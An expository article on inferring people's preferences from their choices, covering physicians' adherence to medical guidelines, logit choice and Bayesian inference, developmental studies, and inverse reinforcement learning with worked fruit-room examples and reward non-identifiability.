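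The table gives some of the results. The last row compares physicians' children with other officers' children, and the other rows compare physicians with other officers.

| Care | What guidelines favour | Average rate | Difference for physicians, in percentage points | Distinguishable from zero? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesarean, excluding twins, breech births and mothers who had one before | Less | 18.4% | −2.9 | Yes |
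| Chest X-ray before low-risk surgery | Less | 9.6% | −2.2 | Yes |
| Any unnecessary test before low-risk surgery | Less | 35.1% | −0.5 | No |
| All the recommended yearly diabetes checks | More | 57.8% | +0.6 | No |
| Statins for at least 80% of the year, with cardiovascular disease | More | 46.7% | −1.7 | No |
| Share of days covered by blood pressure medicine in the first year | More | 72.3% | +1.9 | Yes |
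| Chickenpox vaccine by age two | More | 79% | +2.1 | Yes |

As patients, physicians followed the guidelines only slightly better than other officers, and not in every case. For care that the guidelines discourage, the difference was generally less than a fifth of the gap between what other patients received and what the guidelines recommend. Frakes and colleagues conclude that giving patients more information would improve their care only a little, since even physicians do not do much better.

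They suggest that patients, including doctors, may defer to whoever is treating them. If so, the treatment a doctor receives may not reflect the doctor's own judgement. A pharmacist buying aspirin picks a box and pays for it, but a doctor having cataract surgery may go along with the surgeon's usual tests. The tests were also free, so accepting one was a little like taking the larger glass and doesn't show that the doctor thought it was worth its full cost. But the tests often required an extra visit, which gave an informed patient some reason to refuse.

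Deference and free care can't easily explain the results for medicines. Even if physicians had matched the top of the estimated range, only about half of those with cardiovascular disease would have taken statins for 80% of the year. Some may have had side effects or doubted the advice, but others probably knew the statins were good for them and just forgot to take them.

### Expert choice as a standard

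A later Swedish study, *A Taste of Their Own Medicine* (Finkelstein, Persson and colleagues, 2022), found that doctors follow guidelines on prescription drugs less often than other patients do. It used records for 5.9 million people to measure whether patients followed 63 government guidelines. Patients without a doctor in the close family followed them 54.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% for similar patients who were doctors or had a doctor as a partner, parent or child. The gap was larger for doctors themselves, at 8.4 percentage points.

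Doctors might depart from guidelines because they know when a general rule doesn't fit a particular patient. Some evidence supports this. For example, among guidelines against taking certain drugs in pregnancy, the gap was 2.3 points where the warning was weaker and 1.2 points where it was stronger. But the gap remained even for guidelines backed by strong evidence, and Finkelstein and colleagues cite other research in which patients did worse when practitioners departed from prescribing guidelines. They conclude that it isn't clear whether informed patients' choices are a good standard here, because these patients may be overconfident or mistaken.

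The gap was widest for antibiotics, at 5.2 points. The guidelines recommend starting with drugs that target fewer kinds of bacteria, partly to protect public health. A doctor whose child has an infection may prefer a broader drug because it seems more likely to work. If the doctor is right, the broader drug is better for the child, but everyone may be worse off if all parents choose it. An observer who uses the doctor's choice as a standard therefore has to decide whether it should measure what is good for the patient or for the public.

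The studies of doctors don't contradict the study of pharmacists, because the choices are so different. A pharmacist buying aspirin makes a single decision, alone and with their own money, that hardly affects anyone else. If they know what is in both boxes, little else can lead them to choose badly. Besides knowledge, taking a statin every day for years requires a prescription, a good memory and persistence. An observer would learn more about what doctors think of statins by asking what they would advise a close friend to take than by counting how often they refill their own prescriptions.

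## Weighing choices that may be mistaken

A doctor who forgets to take a statin may still think it is worth taking. Line 1 of the argument from the small glass holds only if people don't take what they like less. If they sometimes do so by mistake, no single choice can prove which good is better, but a choice can still make one answer more probable than another. To work out by how much, an observer needs to know how often people take each option, given what the options are worth to them, and how to infer those values from a choice.

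### The logit choice rule and Bayes' rule

Under the *logit choice rule*, also known as softmax or Boltzmann choice, people take better options more often but not always. The probability that they take option x is

P(x) = e^(βU(x)) ÷ [the sum of e^(βU(y)) for every option y on offer, including x].

U(x) is what x is worth to the chooser. The *noise parameter* β measures how closely choices follow value, and a higher β means less noise. If β is 0, people choose at random, and as β grows they get closer to always taking the best option. With two options, the chance of taking the better one depends only on β and the difference in value. If β is 1, people take an option that is better by 1 about 73% of the time, and one that is better by 2 about 88% of the time.

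The logit rule can also describe people who make no mistakes. Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues (2014) explain in *The Child as Econometrician* that people may always take what they value most, but their choices look noisy to an observer who can't see some of the features they value. When the value of these hidden features follows a particular bell-shaped curve, called the Gumbel distribution, the choices follow the rule exactly.

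*Bayes' rule* leads back from the choice to the values:

P(v | c) = P(c | v) × P(v) ÷ P(c).

Here v is a hypothesis about what the goods are worth, and c is the choice. P(v), the *prior*, is how probable the observer thought v was before the choice. P(c | v) is the probability of the choice if v is true, which comes from the logit rule. P(c) is the average of P(c | v) over all hypotheses, weighted by their priors. P(v | c) is how probable the observer should think v is after seeing the choice. Many methods of inverse reinforcement learning apply these two rules to sequences of actions.

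### One A against one, two or ten B

Suppose one unit of B is worth 1 to the chooser. One unit of A is worth either 3 or 1, and the observer thinks these are equally likely. Value is proportional to amount, and β is 1.

| Offer | Chance of taking A if it is worth 3 | Chance of taking A if it is worth 1 | Probability that A is worth 3, if the chooser takes A | Probability that A is worth 3, if the chooser takes B |
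|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 A or 1 B | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.19 |
| 1 A or 2 B | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 1 A or 10 B | 0.0009 | 0.0001 | 0.88 | 0.50 |

In the top row, the chooser takes A with probability 0.88 if A is worth 3 and 0.50 if A is worth 1. The two hypotheses were equally likely at first, so the probability that A is worth 3 rises to 0.88 ÷ (0.88 + 0.50), or 0.64.

The strength of the evidence depends on how many times as probable the choice of A is if A is worth 3 than if it is worth 1, the same as one B. When the choice is between one A and one B, this ratio is only 1.8, because someone who values them equally still takes A half the time. When the alternative is two B, that person takes A only by mistake, and the ratio rises to 2.7. When the alternative is ten B, taking A is a mistake whether it is worth 3 or 1. But the person loses 7 in value if A is worth 3 and 9 if it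 is worth 1, and larger mistakes are much rarer, so the ratio is 7.4.

If the chooser takes the ten B, the observer learns almost nothing, because people do this 99.91% of the time if A is worth 3 and 99.99% of the time if it is worth 1. The observer learns more from a choice of the larger amount when the two amounts are closer. If the chooser takes two B over one A, the probability that A is worth 3 falls to 0.27.

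An observer planning a test shouldn't offer ten B, even though the choice of A over ten B is the strongest evidence in the table, because the chooser will almost certainly take the ten B. Suppose the observer offers each of many choosers one A or some B, and then guesses that A is worth 3 to those who took it and 1 to the rest. She will be right about 73% of the time if she offers two B, 69% if she offers one, and barely more than 50% if she offers ten. Two B works best because its value is halfway between the two possible values of A.

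The conclusion also depends on the prior. If the observer had thought there was only a 10% chance that A was worth 3, seeing someone take A over two Bs would raise this to 23%. She would still think it more likely that A was worth 1 and that the chooser had slipped or had a reason she couldn't see.

More choices can overcome a low prior. Each time the same person takes A over two B, the odds that A is worth 3 are multiplied by 2.7, so two choices raise the probability from 0.5 to 0.88. This assumes that the person's mistakes are independent. If someone takes A because they wrongly believe that B has spoiled, they will keep taking A, and the repeated choices provide no further evidence.

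### When a choice is too surprising

Under these assumptions, people take one A over ten B about once in 2,000 offers. An observer who sees this should question her assumptions before settling on 0.88.

Suppose she allows a 1% chance that the chooser isn't looking and picks at random. Such a person takes A half the time, far more often than once in 2,000. After seeing the chooser take A over ten B, she should be 91% sure that the chooser wasn't looking, and the probability that A is worth 3 is only 0.54. When the offer is two B, the same 1% allowance makes almost no difference, and the probability stays at 0.73.

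She might instead allow a 1% chance that A is worth 12, a possibility she had left out before. Someone who values A at 12 takes it over ten B 88% of the time, so after seeing that choice she should be 95% sure that A is worth 12. A very surprising choice may therefore mean that A is much better than she had imagined, or that the chooser picked almost without looking. She can tell these apart by offering A against one B as well as against ten. A person who isn't looking takes the single B half the time, while someone who values A at 12 almost never does.

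How surprising the choice is also depends on the choice rule. *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making* (Jern, Lucas and Kemp, 2017) compares the logit rule with a simpler one, in which the probability of choosing an option equals its share of the total value on offer. Under the simpler rule, someone who values A at 3 takes one A over ten B with probability 3/13, and someone who values it at 1 does so with probability 1/11. The choice then happens about one time in six, and seeing it raises the probability that A is worth 3 to only 0.72, compared with 0.88 under the logit rule. The observer usually has no direct evidence about which rule is right for rare choices, which is another reason to prefer close offers.

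### Finding the exchange rate from noisy choices

So far the observer has known β and the value of B. If she knows neither, she can still work out the exchange rate by varying the amounts and recording how often people take each option.

One pair of amounts isn't enough. The three people in the next table all take one A over one B 88% of the time, because for each of them A is better by 2. (β is 1 throughout.)

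| Value of one A | Value of one B | Exchange rate | Takes 1 A over 1 B | Takes 1 A over 2 B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 88% | 73% |
| 12 | 10 | 1.2 | 88% | 0.03% |
| 2.1 | 0.1 | 21 | 88% | 87% |

Offering a second B separates them. If the logit rule holds and value is proportional to amount, the *log-odds* of taking one A over b units of B (the natural logarithm of the chance of taking A divided by the chance of taking B) are

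β × (value of one A) − β × (value of one B) × b.

This is a straight line in b, so two points determine it, and further points check the assumptions. The log-odds are zero when the person takes each option half the time. The two options are then worth the same, so the number of B at that point is the exchange rate. For the person in the top row, the exchange rate is three.

The slope of the line gives only β multiplied by the value of B. Someone who values A at 3 and B at 1, with β at 1, makes each choice as often as someone who values them at 1.5 and 0.5, with β at 2. The first person cares more about wine and chooses less carefully, but no set of choices between A and B can distinguish the two people. Both have an exchange rate of 3, because halving both values doesn't change their ratio. An observer can therefore learn that one A is worth three B to each of two guests without learning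 which guest would enjoy the A more.

Addessi, Mancini and colleagues (2008), in *Preference Transitivity and Symbolic Representation in Capuchin Monkeys (Cebus apella)*, used this method with five capuchins. They offered pairs of foods in varying amounts to find the ratio at which each monkey chose the two foods equally often. In one session, a Cheerio was worth 0.9 pieces of dried pineapple, and a piece of pineapple was worth 2.4 Rice Krispies. Multiplying these rates gives about 2.2 Rice Krispies to a Cheerio, and the direct comparison also gave 2.2. The rates were consistent in this way in 23 of the 24 sessions where all three could be estimated.

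The method fails if the animal never switches. In 13 of 25 sessions, the capuchins, choosing between tokens that they could exchange for food, always took the same kind of token in at least one comparison. One monkey valued one A token at 2.8 B tokens and one B at 4.3 C, which implies that an A was worth about 12 C. But Addessi and colleagues never offered more than six C for one A, and the monkey always took the A, so those choices set only a lower limit on the exchange rate.

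Noise and the exchange rate are separate quantities, but the same change in circumstances can affect both. *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* fits a curve to choices between two juices and uses its midpoint to estimate the exchange rate and its steepness to estimate the noise. *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* uses the same two measures for two monkeys. When the monkeys saw the juices one after the other instead of together, their choices were noisier and the preferred juice was worth more of the other juice. So an observer who makes a choice harder may also change the exchange rate.

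### How adults judge other people's choices

Jern and colleagues tested whether people reason roughly as Bayes' rule requires. They gave 85 students at Carnegie Mellon University a set of 47 cards, each showing a choice someone had made. For 43 of the students the options were bags of candies, and for the other 42 they were sets of electric shocks. The students ranked the cards by how strongly each choice suggested that the person liked candy X, or could tolerate shock X.

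Students in the candy study judged that choosing a single X over a bag of four different candies was the strongest evidence of a preference for X. This is the same inference as in the small glass example. They ranked choosing a bag with X and three other candies over a bag with one candy much lower, since that person may just want more candy.

For each card, Jern and colleagues used the logit rule and Bayes' rule to calculate how much the person probably liked X, assuming that a bag is worth the sum of its candies. The resulting ranking of the cards had a correlation of 0.98 with the students' average ranking, where 1 would be perfect agreement. For the shocks, the correlation was 0.90.

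Simpler calculations did much worse. One ranked the candy cards by how probable the choice would be if X were the person's favourite. Its correlation with the students' ranking was −0.51, largely because someone with only one bag to choose from is certain to take it, whatever their preferences. Another ranked the cards by how improbable the choice was overall, and its correlation was 0.74. It misranked some cards where X was in every bag, because taking one of four such bags is fairly improbable but gives no evidence about how much the person likes X. The students seem to have used both considerations, as Bayes' rule requires.

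The full calculation matched individual students' rankings less closely, especially with shocks, where a single simple feature of the cards was a better predictor for 21 of 39 students. For those 21, a shortcut such as counting the shocks is at least as good an explanation.

In a second experiment, with 160 people online, Jern and colleagues tested a case where two sensible shortcuts conflict. Lee takes a bag with X and another candy, and turns down two bags with two candies each. Rachel takes X alone and turns down two bags with one candy each. Lee gives up more candy, but Rachel's choice has fewer other explanations. People judged that Rachel liked X more, and the calculation gives the same answer. So a larger sacrifice isn't necessarily better evidence when the person also got more in return.

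In a third experiment, 30 people online compared eight pairs of choices that would be equally strong evidence of a preference if everyone always took what they liked most. In one kind of pair, one person made the same choice more often than another. Participants thought the repeated choice showed a stronger preference, and in all eight pairs their judgements went in the direction the logit rule predicts. They evidently expect others to choose with some noise.

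These experiments show how people reason about imaginary choosers, but they don't measure how often people are right about real ones. Jern and colleagues also kept all participants equally uninformed about the candies, so nobody had to decide how popular X was to begin with.

### Toys from a box where they are rare

Young children make similar inferences. In *Young Children Use Statistical Sampling to Infer the Preferences of Other People* (Kushnir, Xu and Wellman, 2010), three- and four-year-olds watched a puppet called Squirrel take five toys of one kind, such as red discs, from a box. That kind made up all, half or 18% of the toys in the box, depending on the child. The children then chose which of three toys to give Squirrel. They did the task twice, with different toys each time.

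According to Lucas and colleagues, children picked the kind of toy that Squirrel had taken 0.96 times out of 2 on average when the box held only toys of that kind, 1.29 times when they made up half the box, and 1.67 times when they made up 18%. Guessing would give 0.67, and 0.96 was not significantly different from that.

If Squirrel picked toys at random, he would take five discs in a row about once in 32 tries from the evenly mixed box, and about once in 5,300 from the box where discs were rare. If he liked discs much more than the other toys, he would often take five from either box. So the rarer the discs are, the stronger the evidence that he prefers them rather than picking at random. If the box held only discs, he would take five discs regardless of his preference.

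*Preschoolers Use Statistics to Understand Others*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes another experiment, in which children aged 18 to 24 months watched an adult take five toys of one kind from a box and play with them happily. The children concluded that the adult preferred that kind if it made up 18% of the toys in the box, but not if it made up 82%.

Unlike the drinker, Squirrel gave nothing up, because he could have had five other toys instead of five discs. The rarity of the discs rules out chance, but a puppet who liked discs only slightly more, and always took what he liked more, would make the same five choices. He might switch if the experimenter offered him six flowers instead of five discs. Similarly, a guest who searches a rack of fifty bottles of Y for the only bottle of X clearly didn't pick it at random. The search shows that the guest would take a little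 trouble to get X, but not that the guest would accept less wine.

Infants also seem to notice what people give up. *Toddlers Prefer Agents Who Help Those Facing Harder Tasks* describes earlier research by Liu and colleagues in which a character would climb a steep hill to reach one goal but not another. Ten-month-olds expected the character to prefer the goal it had worked harder for. This is closer to choosing the small glass, because the character made an effort for one goal that it refused to make for the other.

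How consistently someone chooses is another clue to what they prefer. Lucas and colleagues report a study in which 31 preschoolers saw a puppet choose toy A over toy C five times out of five, and toy B over toy C seven times out of ten. The puppet had chosen B more often, but 86% of the children inferred that it preferred A to B. The logit rule gives the same answer, since choosing A over C every time suggests a bigger difference in value than choosing B over C 70% of the time.

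### Goods that work together or replace each other

The calculations so far add up the value of the goods in each option. Bergen, Evans and Tenenbaum (2010), in *Learning Structured Preferences*, point out that this makes little sense for bicycle frames and wheels, because which one someone building a bicycle wants next depends on what they already have.

Their model combines the logit rule and Bayes' rule with three standard formulas from economics for the value of a bundle of A units of one good and B units of another. In each formula, α is a number between 0 and 1 that the observer has to infer:

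| Relation between the goods | Value of the bundle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *Substitutes*, which can replace each other | αA + (1 − α)B | Two brands of cherry soda |
| *Complements*, which people need in a fixed ratio | The smaller of αA and (1 − α)B | Bicycle frames and wheels |
| *Cobb-Douglas* goods, which work best in some ratio but are also useful in others | A^α × B^(1−α) | Days on a beach and days on a cruise |

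For the bicycle, if A counts frames and B counts wheels, α is 2/3. One frame and two wheels are then worth 2/3, and extra wheels add no value without another frame.

In an online test of the model, Bergen and colleagues gave 480 people stories like this one and asked which option the character should take. John once chose three days on the beach and four on a cruise instead of four on the beach and two on a cruise. This year he can have either five days of each or eight on the beach and two on a cruise.

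If beach days and cruise days are substitutes, John's earlier choice shows that a beach day is worth at most two cruise days to him. He should take eight beach days and two cruise days if a beach day is worth between one and two cruise days, and five of each if it is worth less than one. If they are complements, he should take five of each, because any ratio that made three beach days and four cruise days better than four and two also makes five and five better than eight and two.

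People's answers depended on the kind of goods in the story, even when the numbers were the same. In three of the four stories about complements, their answers correlated at 0.86 or 0.87 with the predictions of the complements formula, but only at 0.23 to 0.41 with those of the substitutes formula. In all four stories about substitutes, the substitutes formula predicted their answers much better. Bergen and colleagues found no evidence that people treated Cobb-Douglas goods differently from substitutes.

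However, people may not calculate values this way. A simple shortcut, choosing the bundle whose ratio of goods is closest to that of the bundle John chose before, predicted answers about complements roughly as well as the formulas did. Bergen and colleagues think their formulas better captured how strongly people favoured one bundle over another.

An observer who adds up values when the goods are complements can make serious mistakes. Suppose someone with a frame and no wheels takes two wheels over five frames. The observer infers that a wheel is worth at least two and a half frames. A month later, the same person has plenty of spare wheels but no frame, and takes one frame over five wheels. The observer infers that a frame is worth at least five wheels. She may attribute the contradiction to noise, lower her estimate of β and predict that this person's future choices will be almost random.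 But the person wanted a bicycle both times, and an observer who knew that could have predicted both choices.

A guest eating Stilton may take a small glass of port over a large glass of claret because port goes well with the cheese. An observer can infer that the guest thinks port is better with Stilton, but has to repeat the offer without the cheese to learn whether the guest also thinks port is better on its own.

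Substitutes cause a different problem when they appear as separate options. In an example that Jern and colleagues take from the economist Daniel McFadden, a commuter can drive or take a red bus, and then the city adds an otherwise identical blue bus. Under the logit rule, choosing to drive is now stronger evidence that the commuter likes driving, although they have given up nothing more. In the running example, suppose the chooser can take one A or one of two identical Bs. If they take A, the formula raises the probability that A is worth 3 to 0.70, instead of 0.64 with only one B available. An observer can avoid this by counting identical options as one, or by using a rule that allows the hidden reasons for liking one bus to apply to the other.

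## Inverse reinforcement learning from sequences of actions

Someone enters a long room with a bowl of six oranges by the door and a single apple on a table at the far end. They walk past the oranges and take the apple. They could have had more fruit with less effort, so an observer has some reason to think they prefer apples to oranges.

This is similar to choosing the small glass, except that the person took two actions instead of choosing directly between one apple and six oranges. Walking past the bowl makes sense mainly because of where it leads. The observer has to work out what each action was worth when some actions were only a means to others. Methods that do this are called *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL). Ordinary reinforcement learning does the reverse. A programmer supplies a score for each action, and the program learns by trial and error how to score well.

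### Describing the room

Both kinds of learning use the same description of a decision problem, which Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out in a survey of the field. It has five parts:

- *States* are the situations the person can be in. Here they are at the bowl, at the table or gone.
- *Actions* are what the person can do in each state. At the bowl, they can take the oranges, walk on or leave with nothing. At the table, they can take the apple or leave with nothing. To keep things simple, taking fruit ends the visit and nobody walks back.
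- *Transitions* are the probabilities of each next state, given the current state and action. Walking on always leads to the table here, but in another room a door might sometimes be locked.
- The *reward function* gives each action in each state a number for what it is worth in itself, apart from what it leads to.
- The *discount factor*, γ, is a number from 0 to 1 by which the person multiplies a reward for each step they have to wait.

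The person tries to maximize the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward for the first action, r₁ is the reward for the second, and so on.

Suppose Ann's rewards are 2 for taking the oranges, −1 for walking, 5 for taking the apple and 0 for leaving with nothing. If γ is 1, walking to the apple gives her −1 + 5 = 4, which is more than the 2 she gets from the oranges. If γ is 0.5, walking to the apple gives her −1 + 2.5 = 1.5, so she takes the oranges, even though the apple's reward is still more than twice theirs. Taking the nearer fruit therefore doesn't show which fruit she ranks higher, just as taking the larger glass didn't settle the ranking earlier. From here on, γ is 1 unless stated otherwise.

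### The problem as Ng and Russell posed it

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of finding a reward function for which an expert's observed behaviour is the best possible. The observer knows the states, actions, transitions and discount factor. Rudolf Kálmán posed a version of this problem for control systems in 1964, and Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave it its present form in 2000.

Ng and Russell hoped to model how people and animals learn and to give machines goals. Few people could write down a reward function for scrambling an egg, though many could demonstrate how to scramble one.

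A reward of zero for everything always solves the problem as stated. Every plan then has a total of zero, so whatever the expert does is as good as anything else. Purchases raised the same difficulty, because any purchase is consistent with a buyer who is indifferent between all bundles. Different, less trivial rewards can also explain the same behavior. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) point out in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* that someone who moves from A to B may like B or may just dislike A.

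Ng and Russell proposed choosing the reward function under which the expert's behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This excludes a reward function that is zero everywhere, but it is hard to see why the expert's real reward function should be the one with the widest margin. Brian Ziebart and colleagues later objected that real behaviour is noisy and sometimes poor, so a method shouldn't require it to beat every alternative.

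### The maximum-entropy method

Ziebart's group published their own method in 2008. It applies the logit rule to whole sequences of actions. If actions have certain results and there is no discounting, the chance of each complete route is proportional to e raised to its total reward. With the noise parameter β at 1, Ann behaves like this:

| Route | Total reward | How often Ann takes it |
|---|---|---|
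| Walk on and take the apple | 4 | 86.2% |
| Take the oranges | 2 | 11.7% |
| Leave from the bowl with nothing | 0 | 1.6% |
| Walk on and leave with nothing | −1 | 0.6% |

The observer sees only the last column and wants to recover the rewards. She begins by choosing *features*, which are countable things about a route. Here they are bowls of oranges taken, walks to the table and apples taken. She assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of these, so that the unknowns are three weights. Then she goes through the following steps:

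1. She guesses the weights. Suppose she starts with zero for all three.
2. She works backwards from the end. With zero weights, the logit rule gives a 50% chance of taking the apple at the table. The value of being at the table is the logarithm of the sum of e^(reward) over the actions there, which is ln 2, or 0.69. At the bowl, this makes walking on worth 0.69 and the other two actions worth 0, so the chances are 50%, 25% and 25%.
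3. She works forwards from the start, using these chances to calculate how often each feature would occur in an average visit.
4. She adjusts each weight in proportion to the observed count minus the predicted count.
5. She repeats steps 2 to 4 until the counts match.

| Feature | Observed per visit | Predicted per visit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowls of oranges | 0.12 | 0.25 | −0.13 |
| Walks | 0.87 | 0.50 | +0.37 |
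| Apples | 0.86 | 0.25 | +0.61 |

The last column is the *gradient*, the direction of change in the weights that most quickly makes the observed behaviour more probable. Following it raises the weight on walking at first, even though Ann dislikes walking, because she walks more often than the model predicts. As the weight on apples grows, the model starts to predict too many walks, and the weight on walking falls again. With small enough adjustments, the weights settle at 2, −1 and 5.

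In larger problems, many patterns of behaviour have the same average feature counts. The method is named for choosing the one with the greatest *entropy*, meaning the least predictable one, to assume as little as possible beyond the counts. Rawat and Rust explain that this gives the same result as finding the weights that make the observed choices most probable. A 2010 version handles actions with uncertain results. Ziebart's group tried the original on the routes of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, and it correctly predicted nearly 80% of the paths held back for testing.

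Assuming noise also rules out the all-zero solution, because someone with no preferences would walk on only half the time, and Ann does so on 87% of her visits.

### The same model in economics

Economists had been working on nearly the same problem since the 1980s under the name *dynamic discrete choice*. In 1987, John Rust, one of the survey's two authors, published an influential early model of when to replace an engine. In these models, each action has a reward that the observer tries to estimate, plus a random amount that the chooser sees and the observer doesn't. For example, Ann might occasionally crave oranges. The chooser always takes the action that is best once the random amounts are included.

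Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the link between the Gumbel distribution and the logit rule extends from single choices to whole sequences. When the random amounts are independent and follow that distribution with mean zero and the matching scale, the economists' model and the maximum-entropy model have identical action values and choice probabilities, so no record of states and actions, however long, could show which model is true.

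The two models explain the randomness differently, though. In the maximum-entropy model, the chooser gets a bonus for being unpredictable, and Rawat and Rust remark that it isn't clear why a person should care about this. The economists' explanation seems more natural for inferring what people like, but the estimates are the same under both.

The two fields also want the reward function for different purposes. Economists mostly want to predict the effects of untried policies and say who would be better off. Denmark, for example, has long taxed new cars very heavily, so there was little past variation from which to predict the effect of a lower tax. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) estimated what Danish car owners wanted from how they bought and traded cars under the existing tax. They calculated that a lower tax on new cars, combined with a higher tax on petrol, could leave most Danes better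 off, raise more revenue from cars and reduce emissions. Researchers in IRL mainly want machines that behave well, so they may not mind whether a robot that scrambles the egg properly has the same reward function as the cook.

### Routes in Google Maps

The largest published application of IRL is a practical one. Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2023), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, trained a model on 110 million trips people made while navigating with the app. The states are stretches of road, the actions are turns, and the features include expected travel time, distance, road surface and speed limit. The largest version has 360 million parameters because it can give each stretch of road its own reward. An ordinary search program can then use these rewards to find the route with the highest total reward to any destination.

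Barnes and colleagues compared this with a system that picks the fastest route after adding hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. They counted a suggested route as correct only if it matched the traveller's route exactly. In relative terms, the share of correct routes rose by 15.9% for driving and 24.1% for mopeds and other two-wheelers. For driving worldwide, it rose from about 43% of trips to about 50%.

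About half of the gain for driving seems to come from the road-by-road rewards. In the nine cities used for development, the hand-tuned system matched 43% of driving routes. A neural network that scored roads by their general features matched 46%, and adding a separate reward for each stretch of road raised this to 50%. These separate rewards may have little to do with drivers' preferences. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because it had a gate, which is never closed. Drivers kept using the road, and the model learned a large positive reward for the gated stretch, which cancelled the map's penalty. This improved the suggested routes, but interpreting the reward as a preference would lead to the false conclusion that drivers like passing the gate.

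*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026), a review of such methods in transport research, warns that a model can match people's paths without recovering their preferences. A parent may avoid a toll road to save money or because they have to drop a child at a school on another street. A flexible reward function can fit the detour equally well in both cases.

### Ann and Ben

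Even if the map is perfect and the observer has unlimited data, behaviour doesn't settle the reward function. Suppose Ben visits the same room as Ann and makes every choice exactly as often as she does. His rewards could still be very different:

| Place | Action | Ann's reward | Ben's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl | Take the oranges | 2 | 2 |
| Bowl | Walk on to the table | −1 | 3 |
| Bowl | Leave with nothing | 0 | 0 |
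| Table | Take the apple | 5 | 1 |
| Table | Leave with nothing | 0 | −4 |

Ben enjoys the walk and hates to leave the table empty-handed. The apple gives Ann more reward than the oranges do, but gives Ben less.

Ben gets 4 more than Ann for walking to the table and 4 less for whatever he does there. The loss always cancels the gain, so the difference never affects what he does. At the table, each of them gets 5 more for taking the apple than for leaving. At the bowl, each can get 2 from the oranges or a total of 4 from walking to the table and taking the apple.

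The general rule is to choose any number c(s) for each state s, called a *potential*, and to replace the reward r(s, a) for action a with

r(s, a) + c(s) − γ × (the expected value of c in the next state).

Ben's rewards are Ann's with a potential of −4 at the table and 0 elsewhere. Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 that such a change, known as *reward shaping*, doesn't alter which behaviour is best. It doesn't alter logit choices either. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) states the converse, that once the scale of the noise is fixed, every reward function that produces the same choices differs from the true one by a potential.

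The observer in the earlier example recovered Ann's rewards only because she used features under which leaving earned no reward in either place. If she had added a fourth feature for leaving the table with nothing, Ben's weights would have fitted just as well.

### Fixing the reward of one action

Economists usually deal with this by assuming they know the reward of one action in every state, often the action of doing nothing or walking away. Here the observer might set the reward for leaving with nothing at 0 in both places.

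She can then work backwards, starting at the table, where the person takes the apple about 148 times for each time they leave. The natural logarithm of 148 is about 5, so the apple is worth 5. The value of being at the table is ln(e⁵ + 1), or about 5.01. At the bowl, the person takes the oranges 7.4 times as often as they leave, so the oranges are worth 2. They walk on 55 times as often as they leave, so the walk and being at the table are together worth 4.01, which makes the walk itself worth −1.

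These are Ann's rewards. If the person in the room was Ben, the observer has the order of the fruits wrong, yet her model still predicts all his choices correctly. Rawat and Rust call the assumption "far from innocuous" for this reason. How reasonable it is depends on the case. They describe work by Lee, Sudhir and Wang (2026) on people reading serialised fiction, which sets the reward for giving up the story at zero. That seems plausible for a casual reader, but less so for someone who has read forty chapters and badly wants to know the ending.

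Other assumptions can take its place. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) shows that knowing the average reward across the actions in each state, under any fixed weighting, is enough. The observer can then use standard classification software to estimate how often people take each action, and a few regressions to get the rewards. Shehab and colleagues let rewards change over time and look for the solution in which they change least often. Assumptions like these make the answer unique, or at least narrow it down, but the observer can't tell from the choice data whether they are true.

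### Changing the room

A better way to tell Ann from Ben is to change what their actions lead to. Suppose someone locks the way to the table on half of all visits, at random. People find out whether it is locked only after walking, and if it is, they have to go home with nothing. For Ann, walking on is now worth 1.5, which is −1 plus half the value of being at the table. For Ben, whose value at the table is 1.01, it is worth 3 plus half of that, or 3.5. Ann now walks on 35% of the time and Ben 80%, so the observer can soon tell which one she is watching.

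Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that an observer who sees logit choices made with the same reward function in two suitably different environments can recover the rewards up to a single constant added to all of them. Adding the same constant to the apple and the oranges doesn't change their order. The environments can differ in their transitions or in the discount factor, and *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the exact condition the two must meet.

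The locked door doesn't quite meet this condition. Every visit starts at the bowl, so adding 10 to all three rewards there wouldn't change what the person does in either version of the room. To determine the level of those rewards too, the observer would have to see the person decide whether to go to the bowl, with varying chances of getting there. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that an observer who can choose any transitions needs only a small number of experiments to recover the reward function as fully as is theoretically possible.

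Real people are harder to experiment on, and their rewards may change between environments. For example, someone who has found a door locked three times may start to dislike walking to it.

### What more data can do

Watching the same room for longer helps with a different problem, the sampling error in observed frequencies. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) prove that when the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the squared error in the weights and the model's excess error in predicting whole sequences both shrink in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of observed sequences. Earlier guarantees for IRL had such errors shrinking in proportion to 1/√n. Observing a hundred times as many sequences therefore reduces the new bound to a hundredth of its size, compared with a tenth at the earlier rate. The result doesn't require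 the chooser to visit every state, and the prediction guarantee holds even if no weights fit the chooser exactly.

But Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure error in the weights by its effect on behaviour. Mistaking Ann's weights for Ben's has no effect on behaviour in that room, so it counts as no error. A million more visits would leave the observer just as unsure which fruit has the higher reward.

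For many purposes this is harmless. Van der Laan and colleagues show that an observer can compare any two plans in the same environment without knowing the true rewards, by using the logarithm of each action's observed probability as if it were the reward. For both Ann and Ben, this gives −2.15 for taking the oranges, −0.14 for walking on and −0.01 for taking the apple. Walking on and taking the apple therefore beats taking the oranges by 2, which is the correct difference for both of them. They also give confidence intervals for such comparisons, which flexible IRL methods had generally lacked.

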